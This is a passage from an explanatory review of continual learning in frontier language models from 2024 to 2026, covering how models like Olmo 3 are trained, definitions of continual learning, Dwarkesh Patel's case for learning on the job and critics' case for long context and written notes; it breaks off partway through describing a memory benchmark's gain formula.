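# The push toward continual learning in frontier language models, 2024 to 2026

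## How language models are updated, and what continual learning means

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model on an enormous collection of text, shape its behaviour, test it and release it. After release, the model itself stays the same, even if millions of people correct its mistakes. To improve it, the developer trains a new version. Continual learning is the alternative, in which a deployed system changes in lasting ways because of what it encounters in use. Some researchers think a model can never become generally intelligent without it, while others think current systems already have most of what they need. They disagree partly because different groups define "continual learning" differently.

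### From first training to release

Training changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network affects the units it connects to. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in a passage such as "The capital of France is", compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

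Commercial developers publish few details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published nearly all of these details for its own family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the time, machines and data used for each stage of training. The flagship model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems, but it went through the usual stages in the usual order.

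*Pretraining*, the stage of plain next-word prediction, took most of the training time. The model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic papers and computer code over roughly 45 days, using up to 1,024 specialised chips. It then trained for two and a half more days, first on text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The long documents widened its *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. If someone pastes a contract into a chat and asks what "the Supplier" must deliver, the contract sits in the context window and the model can apply its definitions straight away. This is called *in-context learning*, and it does not change the model's weights.

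A pretrained model does little more than continue text. If asked for a polite reminder about an overdue invoice, it might well produce a list of similar requests. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. The team began with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. They used about 2.25 million prompts, each paired with a worked answer. Next, they trained the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, to push it toward the better kind.

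*Reinforcement learning* came last. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the result. For open conversation, the Olmo team used another language model as the scorer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that many chatbot developers use, the scores come from people's ratings. If raters keep preferring short answers to rambling ones, the model's answers get shorter.

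Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of the model's own attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, divides the work between a generator, which writes answers, and a trainer, which uses them to update the weights. Answers from the version being trained are *on-policy data* (a "policy" is a model's current way of choosing outputs). Last year's chats are off-policy, as are answers from a different model. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. To save time, the Olmo team loaded new weights into the generators while answers were still being written, so a long answer could begin under one version and end under the next.

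Throughout training, developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at one moment, so that they can return to an earlier one if a later one goes wrong. The Olmo team tried four settings for fine-tuning, compared the resulting checkpoints on a set of tests and some informal questions, and blended two of them.

Further training can make a model worse at things it could already do. A model trained for weeks only on legal contracts, for example, may get worse at arithmetic. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and according to the overview *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, McCloskey and Cohen identified it in 1989. It happens because different skills share the same weights. Training on contracts changes those weights to suit contracts, and nothing in that training preserves the model's arithmetic.

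Large models still lose old abilities when they are trained on new tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on models of 1 to 7 billion weights in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined over successive rounds of fine-tuning, with larger models in that range losing more. Other work in the survey suggests that some of this loss is only apparent, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. On-policy training also seems to cause less forgetting. It tends to find a solution close to how the model already behaved, whereas fine-tuning on outside answers can move the model arbitrarily far from that behavior. But when the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone, scores for general chat fell as scores for instruction-following rose, and the team had to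 mix several kinds of task to keep both.

About 56 days after the start, the team had a finished model to evaluate. A developer then runs its last tests, often with a *red team* that tries to provoke harmful behaviour, and releases one checkpoint. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists the assessments that a checkpoint accumulates: benchmark results, the red team's review, customers' integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's approval. These all apply to the exact set of numbers in that checkpoint, so if the numbers change, the assessments no longer describe the current model.

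A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer's explanatory article *Teaching AI to learn* points out. When a chatbot appears to remember a user, the surrounding software has saved notes in a separate database and added them to the context window.

### One correction at four levels

Suppose a clerk uses an assistant to draft invoices. It writes "payment due in 30 days", and she tells it that her company gives customers 45 days to pay. How long that correction lasts depends on where the system can store it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of continual learning on this basis, plus a frozen baseline with none.

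A **frozen** system handles each query independently of earlier ones. It may acknowledge the clerk's correction, but the next invoice it writes will again say 30 days, even if the request comes a minute later. Few chat products work this way, but a bare model does if the software calling it passes along no history.

An **in-context** system keeps earlier turns in its context window, so the remaining invoices in that session should show 45 days. The correction is lost when the session ends, so she has to type it again the next day.

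A **storage-based** system can write a note, "invoices: net-45", to an external store and fetch it in a later session. The correction then survives as text that people can read, edit or delete, but it helps only if the system retrieves the note at the right moment. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a similar system, in which a frozen model has a memory that turns corrections made after the fact into written rules. Success rates rose as the memory filled but stayed flat for the same models without it. All three authors work for a company that sells memory software, so an independent replication would be welcome.

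In a **parameter-based** system, the correction changes the model's weights, so the assistant will still lean toward 45 days after the clerk closes the session and wipes the store. But no one can inspect the correction as a line of text or be sure that it applies only where it should. The model might have learned that this firm uses net-45, or that invoices in general do, and the update might also have altered something unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues use "parameters" broadly, so this level also includes an agent that rearranges how its component models connect.

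Real systems combine levels. At each level above the in-context one, the developer also has to choose whose system an update changes, either by keeping a separate store or set of weights for each customer or by sharing one among all of them. If customers share one, a correction from this firm could alter the invoices of another firm whose terms really are 30 days.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also formalize this scheme, using *z* for the system's internal state, which can include the conversation so far, the stored notes and the weights. The reply to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. At the in-context level, *z* changes with each turn and resets when the session closes. At the two higher levels, part of it carries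 over to later sessions. The inputs can also depend on earlier replies, since users react to them and an agent may choose its own next input by calling a tool. The results of a single test before release may therefore not hold later.

### What counts as continual learning

The clerk's note would not count as continual learning in the older research tradition. In the classical setting, as Hou and colleagues describe it, a model learns a series of tasks one after another. At each task, the aim is to keep the total expected error on that task and all earlier ones low, although the data for the earlier tasks are partly or wholly unavailable. The model learns through changes to its weights, made in a dedicated training stage before anyone uses it. The central difficulty is that learning a new task can make the model forget earlier ones.

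A much broader definition has become more common among researchers who worry about the safety of AI agents. They call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, a memory file, the program around the model or its set of tools. The clerk's stored note therefore counts, as would a change to the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree on both, but they also count adaptation within a single chat, placing it on the first level even though it disappears when the chat ends. If updates must persist, an ordinary chat hardly qualifies. A session that ran for months might, because its lessons would last long enough to matter.

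New version releases are harder to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude them, along with fine-tuning that a user orders, because neither involves a system that adapts continuously and on its own. A definition about updates *during deployment* also excludes a model whose training ended before anyone could use it. But a developer could fine-tune its live model on each day's conversations and swap in the result every night. This would seem to count both as a persistent update to a deployed system and as 365 releases a year. The definition has no minimum interval that separates releases from continuous updates. If autonomy is the criterion, the classification depends on whether a person decides on each swap or the process runs by itself.

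Hou and colleagues instead treat successive releases as a continual-learning problem, because each round of training can erode what earlier rounds established. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, however, describes the industry's rapid updates as "release cadence, not continual learning."

All of these definitions concern mechanism: what changes, when, and for how long. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead proposes a standard based on results, that the model should become more competent as the world changes. In the paper's experiments, methods that rewrite a model's instructions fitted each new stage quickly and then did worse on later ones. Such a system has been persistently updated, but it is less clear whether it has learned.

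For studying what a deployed system can learn from its users, the most workable definition of continual learning seems to be lasting change that results from use, whether that change is stored in the model's weights or in notes. This definition excludes in-context learning and ordinary new model versions.

### How a new version comes about

Today, the clerk's correction could reach a commercial model's weights only through *batched retraining*, in which a developer collects data over weeks or months, filters and shuffles them, trains offline, tests the result and releases it as a new version.

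Users' words can enter at the first step. For fine-tuning, the Olmo team took about 76,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers. The team removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition or mentions of other AI developers, and reduced the number of greetings and requests for images. It also removed examples that overlapped too much with the test questions, because training on them would inflate the model's scores. A remark about one firm's payment terms probably shouldn't affect the model, and would have little chance of doing so after this filtering.

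Shuffling puts the remaining examples in random order. Each small training step then draws on many sources and dates, so no long run of similar material pulls the weights in one direction. Shuffling helps prevent forgetting and takes little compute, but a system that learns from events in the order they happen cannot use it.

Developers can update an existing model without retraining it on everything it already knew. In a recipe described by Hou and colleagues, developers raise the size of the training steps again and mix a small share of the old data in with the new. The model then absorbs the new text with very little loss on the old. Researchers have shown this for models of up to 10 billion weights. The claim in Transformer's article that developers must retrain a model on all the old material plus the new is therefore too strong.

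A new version may not need new data. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The new model scored 68.1 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, compared with 47.6 for its predecessor, though copies of the earlier model that people already had did not improve.

The cycle then starts over, but the people whose writing and conversations will fill the next collection have spent months using the last version. *Self-induced distribution shift* is a change in a model's future inputs caused by its own outputs. If an invoicing assistant keeps suggesting net-45 payment terms until most of its customers adopt them, the invoices it processes next year will include those terms far more often than they would have without it.

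## The case that models must learn on the job

A new employee who heard once that the firm gives customers 45 days to pay would still know it a month later, and would also have learned a lot that nobody had told her. An invoicing assistant built on a language model can at best look up a note. Several well-known researchers and commentators think this difference is a main reason that language models cannot yet take over whole jobs, and some of them think that overcoming it will require a different kind of model.

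### Feedback that does not accumulate

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, brought the argument to a wide audience in a June 2025 essay. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him a passage at a time for his show. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He kept hiring people because "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would."

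His editors had improved by noticing small things about what the audience liked, without anyone designing exercises for them. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions, which he compared to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student plays until her first mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but no student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

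When Patel replaced a bad paragraph with his own version, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph got better, but only until the session ended. He doubted that a written summary could preserve the improvement, except perhaps in programming, where most of what matters is already text.

He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He expected such learning to have enormous effects, because copies of one model could work in many different jobs and pool what they learned.

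Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. If so, the problems Patel found in his hundred hours came more from a gap in the products than from a limit of the models. Greenblatt thought people learn at work much as reinforcement learning does, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considered both differences of degree, and both were shrinking. In programming, he thought general confusion held models back more than lack of experience did.

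### Skills trained in advance

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) next noted that the laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, since people do not practise every program they might ever use before they start work. If models will not soon learn this way, he argued, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, is not close.

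Patel told a story about a biologist who examines slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that image classification was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. In his view, a human assistant is valuable because she learns such tasks from a few remarks, and most jobs consist of many such tasks.

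One objection is that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Others told him that the labs only needed to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for decades without success.

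The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory that expected a human-like learner in three years would still want its current model to be good at Excel, since customers are paying for that model now. The macrophage example is more convincing because it does not depend on guessing what laboratories believe.

Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually rather than in a single breakthrough. He predicted that laboratories would release something under that name in 2026, that rivals would quickly copy it, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

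### Jobs that cannot be rehearsed

The fullest version of the argument appeared in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. It starts from the puzzle that progress had been much slower in computer use than in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning should work well for computer use, since anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. Patel suggests that a task must also be repeatable. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents work on the same missing feature. But if a thousand agents practised the same checkout on Amazon, Amazon would detect and block them.

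Developers can build replicas of websites, and Patel expects AI systems to do this well before long. They cannot build a replica of an election, a court case or a new company. Each happens once, takes months or years, and leaves it unclear which of many decisions produced the result. His argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Today's models need a very large number of examples or attempts to learn a skill in training.
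2. Many valuable jobs cannot supply that number, because nobody can copy and replay the situations they involve.
3. Practice on replayable tasks will not generalise well enough to make up for this.
4. The information that a model lacks appears when it does the real work.
5. Lessons from that work will last and build up across users only if they reach the model's weights.

It follows that a model able to do these jobs must learn from a small amount of real experience, through changes to its weights.

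Only the premise about the amount of data is supported by much measurement. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dwarkesh Patel puts the difference at close to a millionfold, though his figures imply a ratio anywhere from about 50,000 to more than a million. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the previous 16 years count as practice, the total is a thousandth or less of the data that self-driving systems have needed.

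Larger models learn more from each token, so a large enough one might seem to close the gap. Patel's reply uses the scaling law from the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. The law approximates a model's prediction error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the term for weights. The term for data could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the error returned to that of a model with the best balance of size and data. With the paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the data requirement falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. The calculation stretches the law far beyond the models used to fit it, but it does suggest that size alone cannot make up a difference of many thousands.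 It has no bearing on how quickly a trained model picks up something in its context window.

The other premises are largely judgements. Elections cannot be replayed, but it is less clear how much of an accountant's or a lawyer's work cannot be replayed either. The argument depends most on the claim that practice will not generalise far enough, which Patel calls an open empirical question. His main evidence is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when people use it with long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this. Amodei was talking about the length of the input, not about whether a model trained on office tasks could build a business.

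To support the claim about weights, Patel argues that a context that grows with every new user would not scale, and that compressing what they learn helps people generalise. Others dispute both points because they expect longer contexts and better notes to be enough.

### The compute spent on users

Patel also thinks laboratories are wasting an opportunity. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to *inference* (running finished models), and that this does almost nothing to improve them. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom exercises but has never been allowed an internship.

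One company's accounts now allow a partial check. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is the registration document that the company filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public. Working from it, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated how much of the company's compute spending went to serving customers:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
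|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $119 million | $640 million |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share including free access | about 49% | about 34% |

Patel's range fits 2025 well, but the 2026 share falls near the bottom of it, and only if free use is included. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, which probably held the share down. Its research spending also includes staff use of Claude, so a broader definition of inference would give a higher figure.

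Devoting a large share of compute to deployment would not by itself mean that there was much to learn from it. In December 2025 Patel predicted that learning from deployment would bring diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal but the millionth might see nothing the others had missed. Information that users reveal about their own organisations may be valuable mainly to those organisations.

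### Other routes to the same conclusion

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues that models are poor at applying what they have learned to new situations. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, in an episode titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He concludes that developers should stop trying to finish a model before release. His company plans to build a model that learns from deployment, which he compared to a very able 15-year-old who knows little about any profession but can go out and become a programmer or a doctor. The design would include a period of trial and error at work.

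Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, treats continual learning as one of several missing abilities, and in October 2025 he expected the whole set to take about a decade. He compared a person's day to a context window that slowly fills. He suggested that during sleep the brain transfers some of that material into its equivalent of weights, a stage that language models lack.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed explain what they call the *big world hypothesis*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents of similar complexity. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough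 approximation, and it works best when it fits the part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves or its surroundings change, the approximation has to change too. This argument would hold even if models needed far less data.

Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Their brains adjust to the loss of a sense they had relied on for decades.

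For the same reason, Sutton thinks that training on artificial data is "a big mistake", because any simulator is a tiny world compared with the real one. His interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, and asked why the agent could not do this itself.

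The big world hypothesis gives a good reason for a system to keep adapting, but a weaker reason for it to do so by changing its weights. Saving a note about 45-day terms also adapts an assistant to one small part of the world, without changing its weights. Sutton replies that training a language model created new concepts as well as storing facts, and that the creation of concepts should not happen only once.

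David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He is more concerned with the limits of human knowledge. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton imagine a model trained on what people thought 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. To correct such mistakes, it would have to make predictions, act and observe the results. Silver and Sutton want agents to do this over months or years, with rewards that come from measurable effects in the world and depend less on people's opinions of each answer.

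In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik draw on cognitive science. Animals and children learn both by watching and by acting, and switch between the two as the situation requires. The paper proposes an architecture with a system for each kind of learning and a third that decides which to use. It does not present a working system that could be compared with a language model.

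### A memory score of zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. One of them is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

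The zero depends partly on what the paper accepts as memory. It treats very long contexts and searches of outside documents as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. Someone who cared only whether the clerk's next invoice was correct might give some credit to a system with good notes. The equal weights are also a choice. A model with full marks on everything else would score 90%, which sounds nearly complete, but Patel would expect it to fail at most jobs.

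### Whether today's models can be extended

The people who hold this view disagree most about what to do with existing language models. Patel complains that laboratories do not train their models on what happens in deployment, which implies that doing so would help. He has relayed a suggestion from Beren Millidge, the technical chief of the AI company Zyphra, that specialised agents could learn from their work and send what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, expected developers to start with an even less elegant method, adding another round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work.

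Javed doubts that this would be enough. He told Sequoia Capital that developers avoid catastrophic forgetting by averaging over large batches from many users, but most uses supply only one stream of experience. A person who wants to teach a model something specific also does not want to compete with 100,000 others over what it learns.

Sutton says the forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. Each weight would get its own step size, which the system learns. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights it should. The network would also keep adding new units with random starting weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety it started with. Sutton and his colleagues published a method for the second change, *continual backpropagation*, in *Nature*. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from the start rather than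 apply these methods to a finished one, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build such systems, and they were speaking to a venture capital firm. They hope to make the combination work within a couple of years, so their claim that it will stop large models from forgetting is a forecast. Javed expects early versions to perform worse than current models, and he thinks this is why the large laboratories will not try the approach.

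LeCun's doubts go further. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that "just by scaling LLMs" the field will not reach human-level AI, and it distinguishes critics who blame the structure of the models from those who blame the training. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought learning through weights closer than most people assume. A developer could test this fairly directly by trying to extend an existing language model so that it learned the biologist's slides from a few remarks and forgot nothing important. If it worked, Patel would have what he asked for, and Javed would have been wrong about starting again.

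### Forecasts in late 2026

Some insiders had expected faster progress. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In Patel's view, none had arrived by late November 2026. GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor," he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

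In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027, though earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, contains many well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check, and that models have become extremely good at such problems. Once models automate the research, he expects as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If the resulting AI matched the best human experts in every field, it would presumably also learn a job as well as they do, and would do so before 2032, his earlier date for that ability.

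This is close to the plan he called implausible in December 2025. He still thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities, but he no longer thinks this prevents them from doing the research that would supply those abilities. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that nobody would have to collect millions of examples from every job, because AI researchers inside a data centre would first invent a method that needed far fewer. It accepts that current methods need too much data and disputes only how long that will remain true.

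Others are less sure. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers why superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. Millidge described a world in which models generalised poorly and nobody solved continual learning, though he thought models would probably generalise eventually. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed about the obstacle. He expected each new model to catch up with people in some respects but be held back by whatever it still did badly.

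Broader forecasts still differ widely. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, the blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published in late November, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

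## The case that longer context and written memory are enough

Patel's critics mostly accept that a deployed model's weights stay fixed, but they think this is less of a problem than he does. They argue that a model that can read a lot of text at once and keep good notes already has a way to learn a firm's payment terms, its house style and most of what a new employee picks up. On this view, developers don't need a breakthrough in updating weights, because models will use context and notes better as they improve in general, and developers can keep releasing a new version every few months.

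### Replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel's June 2025 essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't affect the path of AI progress. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the solution will be a new type of AI, separate from running ever more powerful language models. In the meantime, he expects scaling existing systems to give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free" (quoted in Transformer). He calls the problem a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive to researchers that they work on it whether or not anyone needs the answer.

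Lambert also considers existing systems to be AGI. Patel's definition is much stricter, so they are partly judging the same systems by different standards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at greater length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks that models that never improved beyond their mid-2025 level would still transform the economy, because people would rebuild their work around what the models could do. He also doubts Patel's saxophone comparison, because Patel's students start with no practice and a page of notes, while a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up far more, and build tools for itself. The teacher can also restart the same model from the same state as many times as he likes.

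Rewritten paragraphs improved the model's suggestions for Patel's essays, but only within a session. In his best point, Mowshowitz asks why Patel did not save a set of these rewrites and start every session with them. Anything the model learned about Patel's style came from text in its context window, which Patel could have kept. This answer works less well for what Patel's human editors learned from watching an audience, since nobody had written that down.

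Mowshowitz also compared the effort put into AI tools with the effort put into training people. Patel had spent about a hundred hours on his tools, whereas an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that loses money for the hospital. Few firms have put comparable effort into a single AI tool, and they have had little reason to, because a better model is always about to appear. Mowshowitz guessed that perhaps ten tricks working together would solve Patel's problems. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both AI that does a firm's taxes and AI that learns on the job. However, he had not built the ten tricks, and his reply offers little support for them beyond his own confidence.

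### Letting notes carry the learning

The most developed version of this view is called *prosaic continual learning* because it uses only parts that already exist. A model works on a job until its context window holds several books' worth of material. Before the session ends, it writes a few short notes that every later session will load, such as the firm's payment terms. It also writes longer documentation of what it did and why, which is saved to disk and opened only when a later session needs it. When the developer releases a new version of the model, that version receives all the saved files and tidies them. General ability improves with each release, and knowledge of the particular job accumulates in the notes.

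Suppose a model has a context window of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the work itself. If it adds 10,000 tokens of short notes a day, it fills the other half in 50 days, and by then a successor may be ready to compress them. At 1,000 tokens a day, which is still more than a page of permanent notes, the space lasts 500 days. Transformer reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could already hold about 2 million tokens.

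Good notes are hard for a model to write. It has to separate what came from the current session from what it would have known anyway, then predict how it will interpret a few words in a later session without the original context. Early memory features stored a lot of trivia, and some models brought up stored facts in conversations where they were irrelevant.

Developers could train models directly to write and use notes. After a model finishes a task and writes its notes, the training program would give them to a fresh copy of the model, along with some similar tasks and some unrelated ones. The score would be the copy's results minus a penalty for the length of the notes. The similar tasks would reward useful notes, and the unrelated ones would teach the copy when to ignore them. This is a sketch of a method, without results. It would change the model's weights, but only during the developer's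 ordinary training.

Developers also have reason to prefer notes because they cost less to serve than separate weights for each customer. Developers process many users' requests together through one set of weights, which spreads the cost of moving those weights through the chip. A customer with private weights can't share that cost with other customers. Patel concedes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large company could keep its own version busy enough to run efficiently, but a single user might get less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency. Notes avoid this problem because they are extra text in the input, so a thousand customers with different notes can use the same weights.

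### How a system writes, finds and corrects a note

ChatGPT and Claude both store notes about their users. A user can ask the model to remember something, or the model can decide that a remark is worth keeping. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests several designs that divide the work of note-keeping differently. In one, the model keeps a notepad and updates it at every turn. In Mem0, a separate memory program extracts facts from each step. In ACE (agentic context engineering), the system maintains a "playbook" of lessons and adds, keeps or drops entries after each task.

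People also write notes for the model. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put a file named CLAUDE.md in a project, and the tool loads it at the start of each session. The file might contain instructions for running the tests and the location of the documentation. A *skill file* describes how to do one kind of task, such as preparing a quarterly report. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have adopted skill files.

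A short file can go into the context window every time, but a large store won't fit, so the software has to search it. It commonly turns each note and each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. Meta researchers introduced the general technique, *retrieval-augmented generation*, in 2020. Asawa and colleagues set up Mem0 to fetch the ten most relevant notes. The search finds notes on a similar topic, but these may still be the wrong ones to apply.

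When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, Claude Code and Codex have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a step called *compaction*. Patel complained that after compaction Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had run into the same problem. He suggested writing the reason as a comment in the code, next to the lines it explains, so that the model would read it before changing them. He did not yet know whether this worked.

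The user or the model can correct a note by editing or deleting it. But someone first has to notice that the note is wrong, and a store that has grown for months may hold several versions of the same fact.

### One note through three sessions

For example, a clerk might work for a firm that gives its customers 45 days to pay. Her AI assistant drafts an invoice that says 30 days. She corrects it, and the assistant stores the note "invoices: net-45".

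On Tuesday she starts a new session and asks for an invoice to another customer. The software finds the note in the store and adds it to the context window, so the draft says 45 days without her having to repeat herself.

On Thursday she uploads an invoice from the firm's paper supplier and asks the assistant to schedule the payment. The supplier allows 30 days. The search finds Monday's note again because it is also about when to pay invoices, and the assistant schedules the payment for day 45, which makes it 15 days late.

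Monday's note was correct for the invoices the clerk had in mind, but it didn't specify that she meant invoices the firm *sends*, which was obvious from the draft on her screen. When the supplier complains, she finds the note and changes it to "invoices we send to customers: net-45; bills from suppliers: use the terms on the bill". A model that had learned the rule by updating its weights could have made the same mistake, and she couldn't have corrected it by editing a line of text.

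Writing the better note on Monday would have required guessing what would come up on Thursday. A system that had kept Monday's whole conversation, including the customer's invoice, would have had a better chance of telling the two cases apart. In experiments with leading models, keeping the whole history tends to work at least as well as keeping notes about it.

### Full histories against notes

Asawa and colleagues built tasks that a model can do well only by learning from earlier rounds. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the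 agent has learned is no longer true. The other tasks cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

A strong model might score well on such tasks without learning anything, so the researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question. They then calculate

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*max − *r*₀)

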